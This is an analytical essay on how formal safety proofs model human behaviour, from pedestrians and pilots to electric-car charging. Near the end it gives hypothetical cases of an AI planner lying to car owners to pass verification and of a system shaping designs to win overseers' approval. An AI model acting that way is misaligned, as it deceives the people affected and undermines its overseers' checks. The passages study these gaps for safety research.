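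In the factory deployment described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when someone entered a zone around it. A reachability analysis found this slow enough for contact with the hands, arms and chest, but the robot would have to slow to about 43% to meet the threshold for the head and face as well. A movement that takes 10 seconds at normal speed takes about 14 seconds at 70% and 23 seconds at 43%. The researchers left head contact out of the scenarios they evaluated, so the 70% setting relies on people keeping their heads clear of the robot.

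Guarding against the worst case does not always slow a system down, but it can require other concessions. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) reports a test on a closed road, in poor visibility, where an obstacle suddenly appeared. A controller based on the reachability game shared the steering and braking with a human driver. The car travelled 4.5 m further in six seconds than under the baseline method and avoided the obstacle, while the baseline car scraped its side. Although the driver was trying to do what the controller was designed to do, the controller still had to leave him some control, and he had to accept its corrections.

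## Statistical models of people and their error margins

A delivery robot that allows for everything a crowd could physically do may never get across a square. If its designers know that people nearly always step aside, they can replace the worst-case assumption with a probability, and the robot can set off. This guarantee is weaker because it holds only while people do each thing about as often as the model assumes. The methods below differ in the measurements they need beforehand and in what must stay the same afterwards.

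### People who usually choose the better option

A common assumption in economics and robotics is that people are noisily rational. They usually choose what they value most, sometimes choose something slightly worse, and rarely make an expensive mistake. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value to a person of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including whatever follows from it. She then chooses $a$ with probability

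$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta \ge 0$ measures how consistently she acts on her values. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and for large $\beta$ she almost always takes the best option.

For the pedestrian at the kerb, the collision probability is 0.02 if she crosses and 0 if she waits. Suppose waiting is worth one unit more to her than crossing, so that she crosses with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta})$. With $\beta = 2.2$ that is 10%, and the risk is 0.002. With $\beta = 1$ it is 27%, and the risk is 0.0054. Because she prefers to wait, she crosses at most half of the time, so the risk never exceeds 0.01, even without an estimate of $\beta$.

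This premise can fail, for example if her bus is at the stop opposite and crossing is worth one unit more to her than waiting. With $\beta = 2.2$, she then crosses 90% of the time and the risk is 0.018. A higher $\beta$ makes this worse, so a modeller who gets her wishes wrong can't correct the estimate by assuming she is more rational.

The result also depends on how the modeller divides up her options. If he lists "cross to the left" and "cross to the right" separately, giving each the value that crossing had before, her total chance of crossing at $\beta = 2.2$ rises from 10% to 18%, although nothing about her has changed. At $\beta = 0$ the chance is two thirds, and the limit of 0.01 no longer holds.

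Engineers can estimate the values from recorded behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Recorded choices cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of $Q$, since doubling every value and halving $\beta$ gives the same predictions. That ambiguity is harmless, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity, fail to determine a unique reward function (the numerical statement of what somebody wants). They add that many learning algorithms are highly sensitive to their assumptions about where the data came from. Two sets of values can fit every recorded choice and still give different predictions of what she will do at a new crossing.

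Learned behaviour of this kind has already been used in verified systems. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) considers machines such as a wheelchair that blends its user's commands with those of an automatic controller. The method uses inverse reinforcement learning to obtain a simplified, randomised model of the user and puts it into a Markov decision process, a model with a fixed probability distribution over next states for each state and action. It then finds a controller that meets the safety specification while staying as close as possible to what the user's own commands would have done. An earlier version, *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016), gives fatigue and failure to understand the task as reasons for the randomness.

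The proof applies to a user who behaves as the model predicts. Suppose a wheelchair follows its user's command 30% of the time and otherwise follows its own controller, which always avoids the stairs. If the model has her steering towards the stairs 10% of the time, the chance of heading for them is 0.03, which is within a limit of 0.05. If she is exhausted and steers towards them 40% of the time, the chance is 0.12, which exceeds the limit.

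### A verified plan with an operator in it

When people are doing a job, engineers often model their mistakes directly. Human reliability analysis, which has a long history in nuclear power, starts with a basic error rate for a type of task and multiplies it by factors for stress, bad displays or inexperience. Suppose an operator misreads a gauge once in 100 attempts. With a factor of 5 for stress and 10 for a bad display, the error rate becomes 0.5. Adding a factor of 3 for inexperience would give 1.5, but a probability can't exceed 1. An analyst can avoid this by multiplying the odds instead, which gives a probability of about 0.6. With either method, the analyst assumes that error rates measured on other tasks apply to this one and that each factor's multiplier stays the same regardless of the other factors.

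Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, built such an operator into a formal model. A drone watches a road network while a human operator analyses its pictures and, at some checkpoints, chooses the next road. The researchers call their model of the operator "hypothetical" because they found none that was both detailed enough and suited to the mathematics. They took its general shape from human-factors studies. In one study of vigilance tasks, response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and eventually settled at 70–80% of their initial level.

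PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* includes public code for a model of an operator who analyzes pictures from a drone. PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes probabilities and expected values in such models. For each picture, the operator's workload is low or high with equal probability, and her accuracy depends on the workload. After a set number of pictures, fatigue multiplies her accuracy by a factor below one. If her analysis is bad, the drone waits and sends another picture.

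The model doesn't fix the operator's accuracy, so this example assumes 0.9 at low workload and 0.7 at high. She then needs 1.25 pictures per waypoint on average, and a fatigue factor of 0.75 raises that to 1.67. Each extra picture takes 10 units of time, compared with 60 for each flight step, so fatigue delays the mission by about four units per waypoint. Fatigue has no other effect in this model. It doesn't change which road she picks, and there is no state in which she accepts a bad picture as good.

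The operator's choice of road creates risk because some roads lead through restricted zones. The Markov decision process gives each road a fixed probability. Because such a distribution may be difficult to obtain and enforce, Feng and colleagues also built a game in which the operator leaves the decision to the drone with some probability and otherwise may pick any road. If she takes the restricted road at one checkpoint 10% of the time, the first model gives a risk of 0.1 there. If she delegates half of her decisions, the game gives a worst-case risk of 0.5. Both models treat her accuracy with pictures as probabilistic, so the game treats some of her behaviour statistically and some as adversarial, depending on what the modeller thinks they can measure.

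The two published listings also differ, probably because of a typo that may exist only in the online copy. In the Markov decision process, a tired operator under high workload sometimes produces a bad analysis. In the game, both outcomes listed for her are good, so she never fails. A model checker would not reject this error, because the probabilities still add up to one. A reader can find it by comparing the listings, which supports writing models of people in a form that people can read.

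Researchers can also study real operators instead of assuming a hypothetical one. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues modelled an operator who helps check a drone's reported position while an attacker feeds the drone false data, and ran experiments with people to identify the strategies they use (*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, 2019).

### Intervals in place of exact rates

An experiment with twenty operators doesn't yield an exact error rate. The modeller can admit this by giving each transition a range of probabilities, which turns the Markov decision process into an interval model. For a state $s$ and action $a$, let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of distributions that respect all the ranges. If $V_k(s)$ is the worst-case probability of eventual harm from state $s$ at step $k$, then

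$$V_k(s) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{k+1}(s').$$

An analyst can easily compute the maximum risk by giving every outcome its lowest permitted probability, then assigning the remaining probability to the most harmful outcomes first, up to their limits. Suppose an operator responds correctly with probability 0.6–0.9, misses the alarm with probability 0.05–0.4 and throws the wrong switch with probability 0–0.1. A miss leads to harm in 20% of cases, and a wrong switch always does. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.65. Of the remaining 0.35, 0.1 goes to the wrong switch and 0.25 to the miss, which raises the probability of a miss to 0.3. The worst-case risk is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

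The formula picks the worst distribution afresh at every step, which sounds very cautious. It still contains an assumption that people can break. Suppose an operator answers an alarm in any minute with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The chance that she misses it three minutes running is at most $0.4^3 = 0.064$. Now suppose that 2% of the time she is out of the room for the whole episode. The true figure can reach

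$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.064 \approx 0.083.$$

The range has to hold in each minute regardless of what happened in earlier minutes. With absences it doesn't, because each miss makes it more likely that nobody is there. In the worst case, the chance of a miss is 0.412 in the first minute, 0.429 in the second if she missed the first, and 0.468 in the third if she missed both. The interval model puts the chance of missing all ten minutes at 0.0001 at most, while the true figure can be about 0.02, nearly 200 times as high.

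A modeller can fix this by adding "absent" as a state, or by widening the range to include 0.468, which raises the three-minute bound to 0.102. Adding the state gives a tighter bound, but the modeller has to think of it first. The average response rate won't reveal the problem. If one operator in five is away from the desk for the whole shift and the others answer 75% of the time, the overall rate is 60%, which is inside the range, but the chance of three misses is 0.21.

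### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how much can depend on the conditions under which someone measures a response. The aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. On Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

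According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), when Boeing assessed this hazard it assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input and could counter it by moving the controls normally, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls and would follow memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the requirements on the rest of the design had to be.

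When Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, it reproduced the movement of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the real flights, that fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 automatic inputs over six minutes before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cut-out switches, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The recorded data suggest that the switches were later turned back on. A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the previous flight and landed safely. The NTSB concluded that the crews' responses differed across the three flights and did not match Boeing's assumptions.

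Boeing's assessment relied on an assumption about pilots that served the same purpose as a transition probability in a formal proof, although the assessment itself was not one. It lacked a state variable for the other alarms. Suppose 95% of pilots respond correctly when only the trim wheel moves, and 60% do when several warnings go off at once. A model based on simulator tests without those warnings gives a failure rate of 5%. But the faulty sensor triggers the warnings whenever it triggers MCAS, so the relevant rate is 40%. A larger simulator study without the warnings would only have estimated the 5% rate more precisely.

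The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider how all possible alerts affect pilots' responses, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about those responses. It noted that a joint FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that no method existed to evaluate the probability of human error in a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but certification did not require them and manufacturers did not commonly use them.

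### Error margins around a forecast

Conformal prediction measures the past errors of any forecasting program, even a neural network that nobody can interpret. It requires no theory of the person.

Suppose a program forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers run it on $n$ recorded pedestrians, measure the distance between each forecast and the person's real position, and sort these errors by size. To cover the next pedestrian with probability at least $1-\alpha$, they draw a circle around the forecast whose radius is error number

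$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

in the sorted list. With 99 recordings and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 95th smallest error. The proof is short. If the new pedestrian comes from the same population as the recorded ones, so that every ordering of the 100 people is equally likely, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. (Ties only help.) A bad forecaster gets larger circles, but the guarantee still holds.

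The circle around a pedestrian's predicted position can be much smaller than her reachable set, because it need not contain every position she could reach. To cover her whole path, engineers use the largest error along each recorded path instead of the error at one moment. Stricter guarantees require more recordings. The highest level that 99 recordings can guarantee is 99%, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999.

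The 95% guarantee is only an average over people, which is a weakness. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the guarantee would still hold if the circles covered every adult but only half of the children. Calibrating separately for children solves this if there are enough recordings of children and the car can tell them from adults. The guarantee also requires new pedestrians to be comparable to the recorded ones, which they may not be once the car uses the circles to drive and people adjust to it.

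### Ten thousand households at once

Individual choices matter less when a system depends only on their sum. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names electrical grids as a good fit for the approach. It concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual actions which do not average out under the law of large numbers.

Take 10,000 homes, each with a 2 kW heater that is on at six in the evening with probability 0.3. Nobody can say more about a single home than that it will draw 0 or 2 kW. The expected total is 6,000 kW, and if households decide independently its standard deviation is 92 kW, or 1.5%. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) bounds the chance of exceeding the expected total by $t$ kW or more:

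$$P(\text{total} \ge 6000 + t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{10{,}000 \times 2^2}\right).$$

For $t = 500$ the bound is about four in a million. A grid operator can therefore plan for 6,500 kW instead of the 20,000 kW that a pure worst case would require.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that households choose independently. If the choices of every pair of households have a correlation of just 0.01, because everyone feels the same cold wind or watches the same football match, the standard deviation rises to about 920 kW. Demand then exceeds 6,500 kW more than a quarter of the time, if the total roughly follows a bell curve. Adding the weather and the television schedule to the state removes the correlation they cause, but it does not help when households react to prices that the controller sets.

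### How quickly a guarantee wears out

All these models are wrong some of the time. The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues quantifies the effect of these errors with the bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the error probability per step and $n$ is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps with an error probability of 0.001 per step, the bound is 0.37.

The bound follows by multiplying the chance that the model is right at the first step, the chance that it is right at the second given that it was right at the first, and so on. Each factor is at least $1-\epsilon$ only if $\epsilon$ limits the error *given that the model has been right so far*. The paper refers to an error probability "per step", which could also mean the overall chance of error at each step, without that condition. The bound is false under that reading. Suppose an operator takes exactly one break in 1,000 minutes,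 at a random time, and the model doesn't include breaks. The chance that the break begins in any given minute is 0.001. But the model is certain to be wrong at some point, so the probability that it stays right throughout is 0, not the 0.37 given by the bound. Without the condition, the strongest guaranteed lower bound is $1 - n\epsilon$, which is also 0 here.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the model is right for the entire shift with probability 0.999 and wrong for the entire shift otherwise, a proof for the shift holds with probability at least 0.999, however many steps the shift contains. Many errors are also harmless. For example, a pedestrian who exceeds her assumed maximum speed while moving away from the road endangers nobody. The formula rightly counts such errors anyway, because someone still has to show that they are harmless.

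For the bound to reach 99% over 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes of driving at ten steps a second, $\epsilon$ has to be about 0.00001. If engineers observe no errors in $N$ independent steps, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly $3/N$, so they need around 300,000 error-free steps. If $\epsilon$ were 6.91%, the rate at which pedestrians broke the acceleration limit on Koschi and Althoff's test drives, the bound would fall below one half after ten steps. Those errors surely clustered around particular people and sensor faults, so ten steps is too pessimistic, but a guarantee for a whole afternoon would still require some way to notice errors and recover.

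### Are people too complex to model?

Sceptics think such figures understate the problem. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that proofs will only cover "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Engineers verified the Perseverance Mars lander's software but proved nothing about the physical landing. A model of the relevant part of the world would also need detailed data about its starting state. He holds that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require a molecular simulation of an entire body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

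*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mainly argues that a safety proof needs a true statement about the world, but that the statement can be vague. For example, a model that bounds a temperature at 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Such a model does not need complete initial data, because it covers every starting state that fits the measurements. The paper also rejects the choice between perfect certainty and mere estimates, because a verifier can prove that a probability is at most 1%.

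This answers the objection for a pedestrian's movements, since knowing that she won't cover 20 metres in the next second doesn't require simulating her brain. It also works for the 10,000 heaters, provided the model properly accounts for correlation. It works much less well for choices without a physical limit, such as what somebody does after reading a chatbot's advice. The same reply accepts this and says that guaranteed-safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots.

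Biology falls somewhere in between. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, the reply proposes checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, and treating the virus as harmless if no pair lets it in. As a cautious approximation, the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. This is a far smaller task than simulating a body, so Dickson's demand for a full simulation looks excessive. But someone still has to bound how those proteins interact, and Hatfield-Dodds's point that this kind of work requires quantum chemistry beyond the state of the art applies here too. The test also covers only infection, and a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin can hurt someone without entering her cells as a virus does.

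### Letting a language model play the people

Proponents expect AI to reduce the work of modelling. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda in which a language model writes world models as PRISM programs, a verifier checks them, and the language model revises them. The running example is a delivery robot in a warehouse with human workers. The robot's model might rate a rarely used shortcut as safe because its data include no forklifts there, so Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of a learned model's error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored set of states. Neither assumption suits people, who do new things. A verifier can check the program against its specification, but it would miss a mistake like the one in the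 drone operator's code.

A language model can also simulate the people themselves, answering as a householder or a pilot would. Such a simulation does not give a sound bound. If a plan causes no harm in a million independent runs, an engineer can be 95% confident that it harms the *simulated* residents in fewer than about three runs in a million. That figure does not account for the difference between simulated and real residents, and more runs do not reduce this difference. An engineer can measure it by comparing the simulation's forecasts with what real people did, and then add a conformal margin. The guarantee then comes from the recordings of real people, and a much cruder forecaster would have an equally valid one, though probably with wider margins.

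## People who change their behaviour in response to the plan

Recordings show what people did before the verified system began to affect them. Once the system sets prices, drives among people or gives them advice, they may behave differently, so a model fitted to the recordings can be wrong from the first day of deployment.

Suppose a town has 10,000 electric cars that each charge at 7 kW, roughly the most common power for a fast home charger (Rapson and Shaffer, 2025, *Smooth Operator?*). Over the past year, 10% of the cars were charging in any given hour, so the forecast demand is 7 MW. If owners decide independently, the standard deviation is 0.21 MW, and a verifier finds that the forecast is well below the local network limit of 30 MW. But the plan being verified makes electricity cheapest between midnight and one o'clock. Every owner has an app that charges the car in the cheapest hour,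 so all 10,000 cars start at midnight and draw 70 MW.

The world model was wrong because it used the same 10% at every price. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows a model to include people's response to price, since a world model takes the system's action as an input and a price is an action. But a modeller with records from only one flat tariff has no data about any other. Replacing the 10% with a range of 5–20%, estimated from the same records, gives a maximum of 14 MW, which is still far too low.

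The limit holds as long as no more than 4,285 cars, about 43%, charge at once. To keep the proof, an engineer needs a reason to believe that no price in the plan will attract more than that.

### When refitting the forecast settles

An operator who sees 70 MW on the first night will refit the forecast to the new data. The new forecast leads to a new price, and owners respond to that price too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this loop. In one of its examples, a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

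Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the forecasting model and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its error on a case $z$. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction the distribution is $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which depends on the model in use, so the expected error is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

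An operator who refits after each round chooses the model that would have been best for the data produced by the last one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Repeated refitting does not always produce a stable model. Suppose a forecast lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Each refit sets the forecast to the last outcome, so the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever and is wrong every time.

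Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting settles if people's response is weak enough. They measure the response by a number $\varepsilon$ such that, for any two models,

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon \,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The error function's slope changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the parameters or the data, and the function curves upwards with strength at least $\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, refitting converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$.

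Suppose the operator publishes a forecast of $\theta$ megawatts for midnight, and the apps avoid busy hours, so that the real load is $40 - 0.5\theta$. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If the first forecast is 7 MW and each load becomes the next forecast, the loads are 36.5, 21.8, 29.1 and 25.4 MW, and they settle at 26.7. If the apps react more strongly and the load is $60 - 1.2\theta$, or zero if that is negative, the loads are 51.6, 0, 60, 0, 60 and continue to alternate between 0 and 60. A forecast of 27.3 MW would also come true here, but refitting never reaches it.

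Even the well-behaved case exceeds the 30 MW limit on the first night. The theorem describes where forecasts end up, but a safety limit applies before they get there too. Stability also means only that the forecast matches the behaviour it causes, so a 70 MW forecast that comes true every night is stable even though the network is overloaded each time.

The theory is a coarse model of people because, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, it assumes a smooth response instead of modelling what people want. The modeller therefore doesn't need a theory of motives, but apps that look for the cheapest hour do not respond smoothly. If midnight becomes a hundredth of a penny cheaper than one o'clock, all 70 MW can move at once, which no finite $\varepsilon$ can describe. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the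 same distribution, so it leaves out people who learn from experience. According to *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), it does not cover the situation before any model is in use, so it cannot express the effect of switching the system on. Finding that effect requires someone to change a price and watch what people do.

### Field evidence on synchronised charging

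In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 202 electric cars in Alberta to three groups in July 2023. Owners of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home in off-peak hours, which lowered their electricity price by about 19%. Owners of another 70 earned the same for all home charging but let software choose the times. The other 62 cars were the control group. Because few streets have many electric cars yet, they put the cars into sets of ten and compared each set's charging, plus typical household demand, with the 12–24 kW capacity of an imaginary shared transformer.

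The discount moved charging out of the evening, as intended. But overloads in the off-peak hours rose by 133%, according to Hirth's (2026) review, in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, and the total number of overloads more than doubled. Scheduling by software halved that total. The transformers were imaginary, and real ones can carry up to twice their rated load for a short time, so the result indicates faster wear more than blackouts.

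A formula that Bailey and colleagues take from Boiteux and Stasi shows why a discount can require a bigger transformer without adding any demand:

$$q_T = \sum_i \left(\bar q_i + \lambda K_i \sigma_i\right).$$

The required capacity $q_T$ depends on each household's average demand $\bar q_i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of that demand, a safety factor $\lambda$ and how much the household's peaks coincide with its neighbours' ($K_i$). A car that charges 10% of the time at 7 kW has an average demand of 0.7 kW and a standard deviation of 2.1 kW. With $\lambda = 2$ and ten such cars charging independently, $K_i$ is about 0.32 and the cars need 20 kW of capacity. If they all charge at the same time, $K_i$ is 1 and they need 49 kW.

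Hirth found six other field studies, and five of them also report a new peak. In a Dutch trial with 600 households by Van Montfoort and colleagues, a fee for heavy use between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. pushed charging past 2 a.m., and for clusters of ten households the new overloads outweighed the relief. The exception is an experiment by Brinkel and colleagues at public charging stations in Utrecht, which capped the cheap periods to prevent a delayed peak. Congestion there fell from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) recalculated real charging sessions from a pilot as if each car had waited for a cheap rate at midnight. On several days in one week of March 2020, the peak would have been well above the one from unmanaged charging.

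Hirth nevertheless argues that most simulations exaggerate the problem. Of the 38 he reviewed, 34 keep the wholesale price fixed regardless of when the cars charge. In a real market, when millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, the price in that hour rises and some of them charge at other times instead. Hirth models the price as roughly $aR^3$, where $R$ is national demand, including the cars' charging, minus wind and solar power. He simulated 100 German households, half of them with a car whose charging responds to the price. After adjusting for the extra electricity that the cars use, the local peak (the average of the highest 1% of hours) rose by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% with responsive prices.

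This result is reassuring for the average street, but a verifier could not use the 5% for the town with 10,000 cars. Those cars are too few to move a national price. When Hirth cut the national fleet to a quarter of its size but kept the same share of cars in the local grid, the peak rose by 78%. A hard limit also applies to the worst hour, when the base case gives an increase of 18%. Most importantly, the model assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how their customers' cars will respond, which in Perdomo and colleagues' terms means the market has already reached its stable point. Hirth, who also runs an energy consultancy, says anecdotal evidence suggests that today's retailers do not anticipate this response.

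### How a random delay makes the response easier to bound

An engineer can change the equipment that carries out people's response instead of predicting the response. Britain did so in *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*. Whenever a charge point is about to start charging or change its power, it must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The certification body BSI explains in *Smart EV charging regulations requirements* that the delay protects the grid when many charge points operate at the same time.

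Suppose all 10,000 owners ask for midnight and every delay up to 600 seconds is equally likely. The load then climbs by about 7 MW a minute and takes more than four minutes to reach 30 MW, whereas without the delay it would jump by 70 MW at once. In any given ten seconds, about 167 cars start, which adds 1.2 MW. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the increase in those ten seconds exceeds 2.9 MW is at most about four in a million.

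That bound needs no assumption about how owners choose their charging times. It holds even if they all follow the same app, because the independence comes from random-number generators in the charge points. The proof can therefore treat people's choices as nondeterministic and use probability only for the machines, which an engineer can test.

The delay does not limit the final load. If each car charges for an hour, all 10,000 are charging ten minutes after midnight and draw 70 MW. To keep the load below 30 MW, the start times would have to be spread over more than two hours and twenty minutes, but the longest delay in the regulations is half an hour. The delay does give the operator time to notice the rise and tell charge points to reduce their power, a capability the regulations require.

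Owners can cancel the delay each time and override such commands. If 20% cancel, 14 MW arrives at once and the load reaches the 30 MW limit in under three minutes. If more than 43% cancel, the load passes the limit immediately. The proof still needs an assumption about people, but assuming that fewer than 43% will cancel at the same moment is easier to defend than a forecast of when they will charge.

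A longer random delay can lower the peak itself. Hirth summarises simulations by Jones and colleagues of ten American feeders (the lines that supply a district). On a residential feeder, cars that started charging as soon as the cheap period began raised the peak by 20%, while randomised starts lowered it by 5%. A central scheduler can also cap the number of cars that charge at once. In Alberta, active users overrode the scheduler in fewer than 1% of cases. However, the cap no longer limits owners who leave, and 20 of the 70 cars in that group left the experiment, compared with nine in the discount group and three in the control group. Software problems explain some of those departures, but Bailey and colleagues cannot rule out that owners disliked the arrangement.

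### Drivers and pedestrians around automated cars

If an automated car always stops for pedestrians, they may learn that stepping out is safe. The car's safety proof may then rely on caution that the car's own behaviour has removed. In the earlier crossing example, a risk limit of 0.01 held as long as pedestrians crossed in front of the car at most half of the time. If they learn that such cars give way and begin to cross 60% of the time, the risk rises to 0.012, although the car and its brakes are the same.

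In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball analysed the interaction between pedestrians and automated cars as a game. His model predicts that pedestrians will be able to cross with impunity because the cars avoid risks, and that the cars will become slow in towns. If a maker responds by making its car more assertive, pedestrians' incentives change again. Refitting a forecast that people react to creates the same loop, but here people may get hurt before it settles.

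Experiments on real behaviour give a milder picture so far. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume, so that the car appeared to drive itself, and observed 67 people who met it at a crossing and a roundabout. People dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. But they met the car only briefly and had no chance to learn how much they could exploit its behaviour. The study therefore gives modellers evidence about first encounters, but very little about how people behave after many.

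Drivers can also adapt by imitation. Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, in *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (2014), had people drive in a simulator beside a line of automated vehicles. When those vehicles kept gaps of 0.3 seconds, the human drivers followed the car ahead of them more closely than when the gaps were 1.4 seconds, and spent more time less than a second behind it. Automated vehicles can keep such short gaps because they react quickly. People react more slowly, so copying the vehicles could cause a crash that a proof covering only the automated vehicles would miss. The effect did not carry over from one condition to the other, so the study gives no evidence of a lasting habit.

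For a verifier, the safest way to use such studies is to widen the set of behaviours. If each person's set already includes stepping out whenever the car is able to stop, she will stay within it even as she learns how the car behaves. The drawback is that worst-case sets lead to excessive caution. A narrower set fitted to the first month's traffic needs an expiry date, because people may keep adapting to the car.

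### Plans that work by steering people

In the cases so far, people's response was a side effect. It can also be how a plan works. Bajcsy and Fisac write the person's beliefs and intentions as an internal state $z^H$ that changes over time:

$$z^{H}_{t+1} = f^{H}\big(z^{H}_t,\ a^{AI}_t,\ a^{H}_t,\ o^{H}_t\big).$$

The person's new state depends on her old state, the AI system's action $a^{AI}_t$, her action $a^{H}_t$ and what she observes, $o^{H}_t$. Because the system's action affects her state, a planner that searches for the best action also searches over ways to change what she believes and intends.

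Suppose a planner has to keep the 10,000 cars' charging load below 30 MW, and its world model includes a detailed psychological model of their owners. The world model predicts that a text message falsely claiming that overnight charging causes fires will make 60% of owners leave their cars unplugged. The other 4,000 cars draw 28 MW, so the plan passes verification. The proof may be valid even though the plan works by lying to people to frighten them.

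A coarse model blocks this argument. If the world model allows any number of owners to plug in, regardless of what the messages say, the plan with the false warning has a worst case of 70 MW and fails. A plan that lets at most 4,000 chargers run at once has a worst case of 28 MW and passes without relying on anyone's beliefs.

But a third plan could use the same cap and also send the false warning. Its worst case is also 28 MW, so it passes too. The coarse model has no variable for whether anyone has been misled, so the verifier cannot distinguish this plan from the honest one. The AI system that proposed the plan may predict people's behaviour much better than the world model does, for example because its training data included a great deal of human writing, so it could still use psychology in its plans even though the verifier's model leaves it out.

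The modeller can close this gap by limiting the planner to a short list of approved messages, which also makes the plans easier to audit. But prices, delays and the order in which households receive power can still influence people. A coarse model also leaves out honest influence. If the operator truthfully warns householders about a fault and asks them to wait an hour, the proof does not account for the cars that stay unplugged as a result.

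### The dispute over human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the general case for avoiding human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Writing about artificial general intelligence, they urged safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without modelling people. One of their arguments is that modelling people can make human checks less informative. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and experts who inspect the design like it. If the system has no model of people, their approval is fairly independent evidence that the design is good. If it has one, it may have used it to find a design that appeals to experts, and their approval is weaker evidence where good designs and appealing ones differ.

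The same concern applies to guaranteed-safe AI, because humans have to approve the world model and the specification before the proof means anything. The engineer who decides whether a list of human behaviours is complete can be flattered, even though the proof checker cannot. This is a good reason to separate the system that proposes plans from the system that helps write the world model.

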